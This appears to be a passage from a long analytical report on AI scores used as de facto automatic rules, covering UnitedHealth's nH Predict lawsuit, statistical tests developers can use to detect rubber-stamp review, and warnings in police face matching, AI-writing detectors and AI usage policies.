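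On this account, the tool is advisory and the procedure favours the patient, since approving more days takes one person and refusing them takes two. But UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinator has the final say on the dates. The forecast can therefore influence when and how often a patient's coverage is reviewed. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient who went through four reviews would face a risk of about 19%, even if no doctor ever saw the forecast.

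Reporting by STAT suggests that the algorithm played a much larger role. The Online Journalism Awards' entry for STAT's series *Denied by AI* describes a company-wide target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and says that employees who did not follow the projections almost exactly faced dismissal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), by Potter, a prominent critic of health insurers, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023.

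The 1% target was an overall one, so long and short stays could cancel out. For one patient with a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, and nobody could predict a recovery that closely. How much pressure the target put on staff depends on how many patients it covered. Suppose the forecasts are right on average and actual stays typically differ from them by 10 days. Across tens of thousands of patients, the average would probably land within 1% without anyone trying. But a coordinator with 50 patients would typically miss by about 1.4 days, or 8.5%, through chance alone. If naviHealth judged her by the same target, she could meet it only by fitting patients to the forecast, and she would have to offset ten extra days for one patient by shortening the stays of others.

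The patients and families suing UnitedHealth make the strongest version of this claim. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecast even when a patient needed more care. Both allegations rely on STAT's reporting. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth denied the allegations without giving details.

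One case is difficult to reconcile with the claim that doctors don't rely on the tool. STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient called Walter, for whom the algorithm had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage, two days before her insurer refused to pay. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, so the case is evidence about naviHealth's practice but provides little evidence about UnitedHealth's. The doctor may also have had other grounds, but a forecast of how long similar patients stay is not evidence that this patient has recovered.

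A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started to use naviHealth and its nH Predict algorithm. Both arrived in July 2019, however, so the increase may be due as much to naviHealth's new staff and procedures as to the algorithm.

Some of the care that patients lost may have done them little good. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study in which nH Predict reduced this kind of care by 13%. The share of patients who stayed over 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%, and the cuts were larger at for-profit facilities, which have more reason to keep patients longer than necessary. The study found no increase in deaths or readmissions, which is evidence in the tool's favour. But those measures would miss a patient who went home unable to climb the stairs, or a family that paid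 for the extra weeks itself.

### What the "90% error rate" measures

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege, "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They call this a 90% error rate for nH Predict, and news stories often repeat that phrase. As Potter explains, the figure covers only the denials that somebody challenged.

The plaintiffs also say that about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. But the 0.2% comes from a study of plans that people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and Medicare Advantage patients appeal more often. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these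 denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

Out of 1,000 denials, that makes 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong is about 10% if the 880 unchallenged ones were all correct, and about 98% if they were all wrong. The true share is probably nearer 10%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, and an appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends in better paperwork.

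Checking a sample of all denials avoids most of this problem. Dinerstein quotes a finding by the inspector general of the US health department that 13% of the advance approval requests denied by Medicare Advantage insurers met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 90%, but it covers many insurers and kinds of care, so the rate for nH Predict cases could be higher or lower.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, not whether the patient is entitled to coverage, so even a perfect count of wrong denials would not give its error rate. Comparing predicted stays with actual ones could also mislead. If the insurer stops paying on about the predicted day, many patients will go home then because they can't afford to stay, and the forecast will look accurate. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' paper had the same problem when they gave a drug mainly to patients whom an AI had labelled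 as sensitive to it. A fair test of nH Predict would need a group of patients whose coverage did not depend on it.

### The case of Gene Lokken

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin. According to the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022 and could not begin physical therapy until the bones had partly healed. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July but stopped on about 20 July, telling him that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". His family alleges that the physical therapist's notes still recorded weakness and poor movement, and that UnitedHealth did not review them. Healthcare Dive reported that the family then paid up to $14,000 a month for his care until he died about a year later.

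Lokken's family appealed and lost, so his denial is not one of the reversals behind the 90% figure, and his case depends on showing how UnitedHealth reached its decision. UnitedHealth accepts that his coverage ended and that his family appealed, but denies that nH Predict made the decision.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed all but two of the claims, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs argue that an algorithm made them instead.

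The two sides then fought over which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota mostly sided with the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth must produce:

- its policies for care in skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, from before it used the tool;
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions;
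- evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care;
- records of its internal AI review board.

The court refused to order UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code and data, or the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee. It also put off ruling on whether nH Predict decides coverage until later in the case. After the order, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, repeated that doctors, not AI, make these decisions (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

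The source code could show how the tool arrives at a prediction of 16.6 days. The staff evaluations and disciplinary files may matter more, because only they can show what happened to a coordinator who approved 25 days.

UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients in a class action, and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those December dates may have changed, because on 1 September the judge told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The judge also let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs' experts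 until 14 October. When UnitedHealth filed its amended defence that September, the court had neither approved a class nor decided whether the tool determined anyone's coverage.

### Who pays for disagreeing

Doctors dismiss most drug alerts, while nurses under a sepsis protocol act even on alerts they believe are false. What each person has to do or risk in order to disagree seems to explain this difference better than the accuracy of the alerts does.

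| Output | What going along with it costs the reviewer | What departing from it costs the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety alert | Time to rethink the order | A click or two |
| Sepsis alert with a mandatory protocol | Time to carry out the protocol | Finding a doctor to cancel it, and possible discipline if the alert was right |
| nH Predict, as UnitedHealth describes it | Little | Little, since a coordinator may approve more days |
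| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs describe it | Little | Possible discipline or dismissal |

Suppose a reviewer thinks the output is wrong with probability *q*. She loses *F* if she follows a wrong output, and *K* if she goes against the output, whether or not she is right. She is better off going against it when *q* × *F* is more than *K*. For a drug alert, *K* is close to zero, so a slight doubt is enough. For a coordinator who could lose her job over long stays, and who never hears what happened to patients who left early, *K* may be larger than *F*. She is then better off following the forecast even when she knows it is wrong (*q* = 100%). Training her to spot errors, or giving her a better explanation of the forecast, would change *q* but not her decision.

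*F* includes her conscience, which is presumably why some naviHealth employees took their concerns to reporters. But the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong forecast, and that harm doesn't enter the coordinator's calculation unless her employer adds it, for example by checking on patients after they go home and counting early discharges against her as well as late ones.

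## How can a developer tell that its advice is being used as an automatic rule?

The patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get the staff evaluations that may show how much nH Predict mattered. A developer that sells a score to other organisations usually can't force them to hand over such records, and it may learn nothing more about a case after it returns the score. It can look for signs of automatic use in records of how cases ended, in its own service logs, and in the customer's procedures and staff targets. Records of how cases ended are the best evidence, but developers are least likely to have them.

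### Override rates and time per case

Developers tend to get outcome records only if reviewers work inside their product. For example, when an insurer's claims handler sees the score and clicks "pay" or "refuse" on the same screen, the developer may be able to store both the score and the decision.

The override rate is then easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that reviewers follow the score automatically or that the score is nearly always right. Telling these apart requires knowing how often the score is wrong. Suppose experienced staff recheck 400 random cases without seeing the score and find that 8% of its recommendations were mistaken (the true figure is probably between 5% and 11%). If reviewers override 0.5% of recommendations, they correct at most one error in 16. But if the score is wrong only 0.6% of the time, the same override rate could mean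 that they catch most of the errors.

Keeping such an estimate up to date takes a lot of work. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, looks at financial fraud, where evidence of a mistake may arrive weeks later and earlier decisions affect which mistakes anyone discovers. Deng proposes that analysts check a random sample of the cases that software would otherwise handle alone. In simulations on three datasets, assuming that the risk stayed constant over time, software could safely handle 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases. Analysts still had to look at 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases, including random checks on about 8%, 13% and 24% of all cases. Deng also proves that past checks cannot guarantee today's error rate unless one assumes a limit on how fast it can change.

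The developer can also look at which scores reviewers override. If the model is good, reviewers may have no reason to override a score of 0.97. But if they also never override a 0.51 when the cut-off is 0.50, the model's accuracy can't explain it, because a calibrated score of 0.51 means the odds are almost even.

Time per case is a cruder measure. A 1,500-word file takes about six minutes to read, so a reviewer who closes one every 20 seconds isn't reading them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. A customer who buys that much output and gives staff no extra time to read it is probably leaving most of it unread.

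But a quick decision may just mean an easy case, and a slow one may mean that the reviewer took a break with the file open. It is more informative to check whether the time varies with the length of the file, because a reviewer who reads the files should take longer over long ones.

### The jump test

Outcomes should change abruptly at one score if users decide cases by a cut-off, but gradually as the score rises if they treat it as only one piece of evidence.

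Suppose a developer sells insurers a score for the chance that a claim is invalid. One insurer maintains that its handlers read every claim and use the score as background. The developer has the scores and the outcomes, and it suspects a cut-off at 0.50. It can test this as follows:

1. Choose a narrow band of scores on each side, such as 0.48 to 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.52. The bands have to be narrow enough that the claims are alike, but wide enough to contain plenty of them. Here each has 400.
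2. Compare the refusal rates. The insurer refused 48 of the 400 claims just below 0.50 (12%) and 364 of the 400 just above it (91%), a difference of 79 percentage points.
3. Work out how much of this could be chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400 + 0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 400), or about 2 points. Chance seldom moves a difference by more than two standard errors, so the true jump is probably between 75 and 83 points.
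4. Subtract what the small difference in risk would explain. The average predicted risk is about 49% in one band and 51% in the other. If refusals rose from 10% to 12% between the previous two bands, one would expect a rise of about 2 points here as well, which leaves a jump of 77.
5. Repeat the test at scores where nobody suspects a cut-off, such as 0.45 and 0.55, where the jumps should be small. A developer that tries all 99 scores from 0.01 to 0.99 will find about five jumps larger than two standard errors by luck alone, so it should confirm any discovery on new cases.
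6. Check that the two groups are similar in other ways, such as the size of the claims. If far more claims fall just below 0.50 than just above it, somebody may be adjusting the details to get under the line.

Out of every 100 claims near the line, the insurer would apparently refuse about 12 and pay about 9 whichever side they fell on. For the other 79, the side of the line determined the outcome. (This assumes that a higher score never helps a claim.)

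Calibration provides another check. If the score is calibrated, about 196 of the 400 claims just below 0.50 are invalid, and about 204 of the 400 just above it. Handlers who could spot every invalid claim would therefore refuse about half of each group. Instead, the insurer refused 364 claims in the upper group, of which at least 160 must have been valid, and paid at least 148 invalid claims in the lower group, a pattern that careful reading could not produce.

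For comparison, Albright found a jump of 12.7 points among Kentucky's bail judges. A program that refused every claim above 0.50 and paid every claim below it would produce a jump of 100 points. The insurer's handlers, at 79 points, are much closer to the program than to the judges.

### False alarms, and gates that the test misses

A jump in outcomes at a particular score shows that something changes there, but users may not be applying an automatic rule. For example, if the developer's screen turns from amber to red at 0.50, handlers who read every file might still be harsher when they see red. In Kentucky, judges' decisions differed by 8 to 10 points at the cut-off where only the risk label changed.

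The developer could remove the colours for a month to see if the jump disappears. If it does, the display caused it, and the insurer may have no rule. A jump of 79 points would still be a concern, because it would mean that the colours were determining the outcome of most cases near the line and that the developer had created an automatic cut-off through its own display.

More scrutiny can also cause a jump, as it did in mortgage lending at a credit score of 620. An insurer might send claims scored above 0.50 to specialists who find more of the invalid ones. The calibration check helps distinguish this from an automatic rule, because even perfect specialists would refuse only about 51% of claims just above 0.50.

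When several things change at the same score, a developer that knows when the customer adopted a new procedure could estimate the procedure's effect by subtracting the jump before that date from the jump after it, as Albright did. If the jump at 0.50 was 10 points before and 79 points after, the procedure probably accounts for about 69 points of the later jump.

The test can also miss a gate. Suppose the insurer has 20 branches, each with a strict cut-off, and the cut-offs are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60. In the combined records, refusals rise by about 4 points for every 0.01 of score in that range. This gradual rise looks like handlers using their judgement, although every branch has a gate. Testing each branch separately would reveal the jumps. The cut-off score also varies for the recruiter who reads the top 40 applications for each job, so the developer would have to look for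 a jump at the 40th place in the ranking instead of at a particular score.

An automatic rule that applies only on one side of a cut-off may produce just a small jump in the refusal rate. If software pays every claim below 0.20 and handlers read the rest, refusals might rise only from 0% to 8% at that score. The complete lack of refusals below 0.20 is more suspicious than the jump. If people were reading those claims and refusing even 1% of them, the chance of finding no refusals among 400 would be only about 2%.

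### Planting errors to see who notices

A deployer can plant mistakes to test whether reviewers would notice them, which none of these measures shows directly. It attaches wrong scores to old cases in which the right answer is clear, then mixes them into the reviewers' queue. It should also plant copies with the correct scores, because a reviewer who overrides every score would catch every wrong one.

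Planting obvious errors solves the main problem with override rates, because careful reviewers should catch most of them however rare real errors are. The test can expose a serious failure with few cases. If a reviewer catches 2 out of 20, her true rate is probably somewhere between 1% and 32%. That range is too wide to compare her with a colleague who catches 4, but it rules out that she catches most planted errors.

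Researchers used the same idea when they gave doctors altered ChatGPT advice, as did Anthropic when it showed paid testers dangerous commands. Those tests took place outside ordinary work. In a live queue, an uncaught error could lead to a refusal letter or a dose of medicine, so the deployer should use copies of closed cases and make sure that nobody acts on the decisions. Even this may be unsafe in hospitals, since a nurse who hurries to check on an invented patient has less time for real ones.

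The test also deceives staff. An employer can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that some cases will be fake, but not which ones, although they may then read more carefully than usual. If the employer uses the results to discipline reviewers, they may start overriding good scores to protect themselves. It seems fairer to use the results to judge the procedure rather than the reviewers, particularly when the employer gives each of them 200 files a day.

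Reviewers may catch a wrong score on an absurd case but miss one on a plausible case, so a good result with crude errors proves little. A developer also can't run the test alone, because the queue belongs to its customer.

### Signs in the developer's own logs

A developer that runs its model as an online service can at least see the requests. Many customers send them through an API, a connection that lets their own software use the model directly. Several features of this traffic suggest a gate, though each has an innocent explanation:

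| Sign | Why it suggests a gate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a number and no reasons | A reviewer would often want to know the reasons | The reviewer has the whole file and needs only an order to read in |
| A fixed output format, such as one field containing "accept" or "reject" | Software can act on it directly | Software displays it on a reviewer's screen |
| Steady high volume, day and night | Few organisations have enough staff to check it | Staff read the night's results in the morning |
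| Instructions that mention a cut-off, such as "we reject anyone below 60" | The customer has written down the rule | The customer is testing, or a person confirms each rejection |

Request volume is more informative if the developer knows how many reviewers the customer has. If a customer requests 6,000 scores a day and has three reviewers who each work seven hours, the reviewers have less than 13 seconds per case. The timing of requests can also help separate people from programs. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that use of its model Claude follows the working week, and that requests for help with business correspondence peak slightly at 10 or 11 in the morning. Traffic as heavy at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. probably comes from software, although a person may still read the output later.

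A stated cut-off is the best of these signs, but many customers who apply a cut-off automatically will never send it to the developer. In Alsayed's hiring experiment, for example, the cut-offs were in separate code, so the model's developer would have seen the marks from 1 to 4 but not who advanced.

If few customers use the scores as a gate, even a fairly good sign will mostly flag customers who don't. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 customers use its scores this way, and a sign appears in the logs of 80% of them and 20% of the others. It flags 40 customers with a gate and 190 without one, so only 17% of the flags are right. That is good enough to justify asking a flagged customer some questions, but a developer that automatically cut off all 230 would repeat the mistake HMRC made with the families.

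### How much work API customers hand over

Anthropic classifies requests on a much larger scale, although it does this to study the economy rather than to find gates. It has Claude sort samples of anonymised traffic by how people work with the model. "Automation" includes directive use, where someone hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, where they automate a task and give feedback as needed. "Augmentation" includes learning, working with Claude on a task over several rounds, and asking for comments on one's own work.

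In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of its API traffic as automation and 12% as augmentation. Its next report, from January 2026, used a million API records from one week in November and classified about three-quarters of API traffic as automation and 64% as directive use (Anthropic, 2026). On Claude.ai, where people mostly type their own requests, automation was 45% and directive use was 32%.

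The categories describe only the exchange with the model, so we can't conclude from them that three-quarters of business use has no person deciding. Suppose two companies send the request "score this CV from 1 to 5". At one, a recruiter reads the CV and treats the score as a second opinion, while at the other, software rejects everyone below 3. Anthropic would probably classify both requests as directive. A manager could also discuss a shortlist with Claude for an hour, which would count as augmentation, and then reject everyone Claude ranked low.

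It is especially hard to tell from the API data what happens to an answer next. Anthropic explains that each record is a single request and its answer, with nothing to link it to earlier exchanges. The September report describes output that "flows directly to end users or downstream systems", but an end user may be a reviewer. The report also put 1.9% of API traffic in a category for processing and evaluating business and recruitment data, but the category doesn't separate scoring job applicants from, say, tidying up their contact details.

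Anthropic separately measures the model's autonomy, meaning how much decision-making people delegate to it. Its example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. A request for a score from 1 to 5 might also rate low on autonomy, even if the score determines whether somebody gets a job.

The share can also change for reasons unrelated to reviewers. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation had "decreased sharply" in its API traffic by February. By then its programming agent, Claude Code, made up a large share of the sample. Claude Code splits work into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. This might explain part of the fall, and it makes the months harder to compare. Anthropic's June report has no new API figure in its main text.

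Cosmic, a software company, cites Anthropic's research on agents, which found that 73% of agents' actions appear to have a human in the loop. A developer can't tell from this figure how much those people decide. Paid testers, for example, mostly approved the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

A developer has to ask users what happens after a conversation. Anthropic said it built an automatic interviewer because its usage data couldn't show what people did with Claude's output. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, mainly about how AI was changing their work. In a similar study, a developer could ask who reads a score before the company acts on it, and what happened the last time somebody disagreed with one.

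### Procedures, targets and support tickets

Most of the gates described so far would have been easier to find in documents than in data. Anyone who knew Croydon's daily targets and its checking rule could have suspected a gate there without seeing any visa applications. At HMRC, the key document would have been the record of the workshop that moved the payroll check.

A developer that can ask for a customer's procedures should therefore check more than whether they call the score advisory. It should find out how many cases each reviewer has to finish in a day, who has to approve an override, and whether agreeing with the score affects anyone's performance appraisal. It should also ask what happens to a case that nobody reviews by the deadline. If the software applies the recommendation, those cases are decided automatically, and there will be more of them whenever the office is busy.

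The developer may already have some of the evidence in its own support and sales records. Its support staff may have answered a customer who asked how to automatically reject everyone scoring below 60, or its sales team may have promised a customer that the product would let it cut its reviewing staff by 80%. The developer can search these records easily and without the customer's agreement.

Written procedures don't always match practice. Reviewers may ignore an impossible target, or may follow the score even when their manual tells them to use their own judgement. Documents are a good guide to where a gate is likely, but the developer still needs to check outcomes to confirm it.

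### Why developers often don't find out

The jump test needs the score and the final decision for each case, but usually the developer has the scores and the deployer has the decisions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain of records that would link the two, running from the source data through the recommendation to the decision and its effects. Without such records, even a willing developer may be unable to match its scores to outcomes. It may also have no right to the data, as in the lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, where the court found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data.

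Customers have reasons to refuse access. The files contain personal information about applicants or patients, and the cut-offs may be trade secrets. A bank that lets a supplier study its refusals also gives the supplier evidence that could embarrass the bank in court. If one developer insists on inspections and its competitors don't, some customers will switch.

The privacy objection has less force against the jump test, because the insurer could run the test itself and send the developer only four totals: 400 claims and 48 refusals on one side of the cut-off, and 400 claims and 364 refusals on the other. These totals don't identify anyone. The developer would have to trust the insurer to count honestly and test the right score. But if a customer won't share even these totals, the developer has some reason to suspect that the customer is using the score as an automatic rule.

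Developers may also prefer not to know. A company that sells a score as advice can say it didn't know a customer was refusing people automatically. Once it has seen a jump of 79 points, it can't say that any more, and if it keeps selling the score, the people refused may have a stronger claim against it. Its lawyers could reasonably worry about asking for those four numbers, even if its engineers want them.

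## Do warnings, usage rules and default settings prevent it?

A developer that doesn't want customers to use its score as an automatic rule can first try easy measures: putting a warning next to the score, forbidding automatic use in its terms, or changing the default settings. Police face matching has had all three for years.

### Face matches as leads

Police can use facial recognition software to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and lists the closest faces. Many departments tell officers to treat a match as a lead, which means they need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

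Jacksonville Beach, Florida, has had this rule since April 2022. Its police department's order describes matches as "strictly investigative leads". In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's there. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that he became a suspect only because the software listed him as a possible match for a man in grainy security footage. The man in the footage was reportedly a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate records indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that time. The warrant application allegedly left this out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

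The complaint also criticises the order itself, which requires officers to make their own identification but doesn't specify what other evidence they need, how to judge the quality of a photo or who should check the warrant application. An officer can therefore comply by looking at the two faces and deciding that the software is right.

Other departments had similar rules. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that an officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, in 2023 testified in January 2026 that a match required corroboration and that there was none. He may have learned the rule after the arrest. In Florence, Kentucky, a detective allegedly relied on a match alone to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, although department policy allowed matches only as leads. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the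 bank. The detective denies wrongdoing, but ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed in November 2026.

These could be rare lapses. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports a Washington Post finding that 15 police departments in 12 states had ignored such standards and arrested people without other evidence. The Florida complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests nationwide. Florida's shared database alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, so very few searches lead to a known wrongful arrest. The warnings may be part of the reason, but nobody seems to have compared similar departments with and without them.

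The true number of wrongful arrests is probably much higher than 15, because people often don't find out that a match led to their arrest. Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the arrest became public only in 2026.

### How a warning gets lost, or followed badly

Williams's case also shows how a result can be passed on without its warning. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that somebody impersonated customers at several Maryland banks and withdrew their money. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face-matching software and sent back the name of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma.

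The investigator told police in the first county that the identification came from facial recognition, but wrote to police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the earlier case. Williams spent six months in jail. A detective in either of those two counties could not apply a rule about face matches without knowing that the identification came from one.

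A judge may also never see the warning. Clearview AI, which sells face matching to police, warns in its search results that they are not a reliable identification. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*, Cleveland police didn't tell the judge who issued a search warrant that they had used the technology. Another judge later threw out the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

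Even officers who remember the warning can follow it in a way that doesn't help. In more than half of the 15 known cases, police looked for more evidence by showing a witness a set of photos that included the person the software had found, and the witness picked that person. This wasn't independent confirmation, because the software had chosen the person for resembling the suspect, and the other people in the set usually looked less like the suspect.

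Suppose a match has a 20% chance of being right. In a photo line-up, a witness picks the right person 70% of the time and an innocent person with no special resemblance to the culprit 10% of the time. If the witness picks the matched person, the chance that police have the right one rises to 64%. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the chance rises to only 26%. An officer who treats the line-up as a normal one will be far too confident that the matched person is the culprit.

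Wessler (2024) argued in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers who heed the warning may make the result less reliable. A more specific rule can deal with this problem. Under a settlement, Detroit police can no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition match and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law.

It is too early to say how well these rules work. Yu and Wessler list 14 wrongful arrests. Three were in Detroit, the most recent in February 2023. But three arrests are too few to establish a trend, and Williams's case took almost five years to become public. The rules at least specify which evidence is not enough, and a judge or supervisor can use the warrant application to check whether an officer followed them.

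### The default was 80%, the recommendation 99%

Customers of Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, choose the lowest similarity score that counts as a possible match. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) left this threshold at its default of 80% and used the service to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people in the arrest photos.

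Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, replied for Amazon that an 80% confidence cut-off was good for general purposes but wrong for public safety. Amazon first recommended 95% and raised this to 99% a day later, according to BuzzFeed News' *We Tested the FBI's Most Wanted List*.

In the ACLU's test, Rekognition made 28 mistakes in about 13.4 million comparisons, or about one in 480,000, so its error rate per comparison was far below 5%. But even a very low error rate can produce many wrong matches in a large database. *Rekognition face matching*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports a later test in which, at a threshold of 95, the software wrongly matched at most 1.2 in every million pairs of different people in any demographic group tested. Florida's database had over 38.5 million images in 2022. At an error rate of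 1.2 per million, a search of that many images would return about 46 wrong faces, plus the right one if it was there.

So a score of 95 doesn't mean a 95% chance that police have the right person. If the 47 faces were equally likely to be right, each would have about a 2% chance. The test also used sharp, well-lit photos, and pictures from security cameras would probably give worse results. AWS warns that even a 99% score doesn't guarantee a match. But AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes the score as a measure of "how likely two faces in an image are the same person", which encourages readers to treat a score of 95 as a 95% chance.

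The recommendation had little effect on the only publicly known police customer at the time. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." According to POGO's *About-Face*, the office used a system, developed with Amazon's help, that showed the closest faces however low their scores.

A list without a threshold can be useful to a detective who properly investigates everyone on it, since the culprit may be in fifth place. It becomes a problem when police arrest the person at the top without investigating. The two uses differ in the same way as a cut-off for checking a loan application and one for refusing it. A higher threshold would reduce the number of wrong matches, but it wouldn't make anyone investigate those that remain, and an officer might trust a "99% match" more than an "80% match".

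Amazon eventually set rules as well as giving advice. As of May 2026, the AWS service terms include a moratorium on police use of Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. Where a law enforcement agency does use the feature in an investigation, a trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, "based on their independent examination of the identification evidence".

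Outsiders know little about how AWS enforces this. It asks people to report suspected misuse and promises to investigate. When a government document disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the document indicated a violation, because the product has many features that don't compare faces. That may well be true, but the public can't check it. Police who lose access to one company's software can also buy another's.

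### Software that guesses whether a student used AI

Universities have run into the same problem with AI-writing detectors, which estimate from the wording of a text whether a language model produced it. The best-known one comes from Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find plagiarism. Its report gives the percentage of the text that the program classifies as AI-written. Like a similarity score, this percentage is easy to misread. A score of 80% doesn't mean that there is an 80% chance that the student cheated.

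Turnitin tells teachers not to use the result of its AI-writing detector as the sole basis for action against a student. For scores between 1% and 19%, its report now shows an asterisk instead of a number, because false positives are more common in that range. Teachers can ignore the advice, but they can't accuse a student because of a 12% score, since the report doesn't show it.

Even with a low error rate, the detector can wrongly flag hundreds of papers at a single university. Vanderbilt University, which turned it off in August 2023, calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted to Turnitin the previous year.

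Australian Catholic University kept using the detector until March 2025. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that October that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures overstated and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any in which the detector's report was the only evidence.

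On paper, the university followed Turnitin's advice, because a score alone could not lead to a finding of guilt. But some students waited months for a decision, with their results on hold. The score had consequences before anybody checked it, as with the suspended Child Benefit payments. Advice about the final decision does not protect a student who loses a job offer while waiting for it.

Courts have considered what evidence a school had besides the detector's score. Early in 2026, a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, a student it had accused of using AI after a detector flagged his essay. The judge found that the university's decision had no valid basis. In November 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to change the grade of a student whose history project had also been flagged by a detector. In that case,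 the teacher then checked the document's editing history, which showed that the student had spent far less time writing than others had. The project also cited books that didn't exist.

The Hingham teacher used the score as Turnitin recommends. It gave her a reason to look further, and what she found would have been good evidence even without the score. Many teachers who get a flagged essay have no editing history to check, and independent evidence about a text is much harder to find than evidence about whether someone was in Florida. When these teachers are warned to seek other evidence, they may still have to either ignore the score or rely on it.

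### What AI companies' usage policies require

General-purpose language models come with similar rules. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. Google's policy on prohibited uses, revised in December 2024, allows automated decisions in high-risk areas only with human supervision.

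Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, is more specific about the reviewer. In areas such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, a "qualified professional" must review the output before it becomes final. But Anthropic says this requirement applies to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. It isn't obvious whether the requirement covers an employer's internal ranking of job applicants.

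All these policies rule out software that sends refusal letters by itself in the areas they cover. None sets a minimum time per case or requires the reviewer to see anything besides the output. The loan officer who confirms 199 of 200 refusals could satisfy a demand for "human review" without opening a file. AWS's condition of an "independent examination" is stricter, because someone who has looked only at the match has not examined the evidence independently. Its rule for medicine is looser, because AWS says its AI services are "not intended to be used by themselves" for clinical decisions but doesn't specify how much else a hospital needs.

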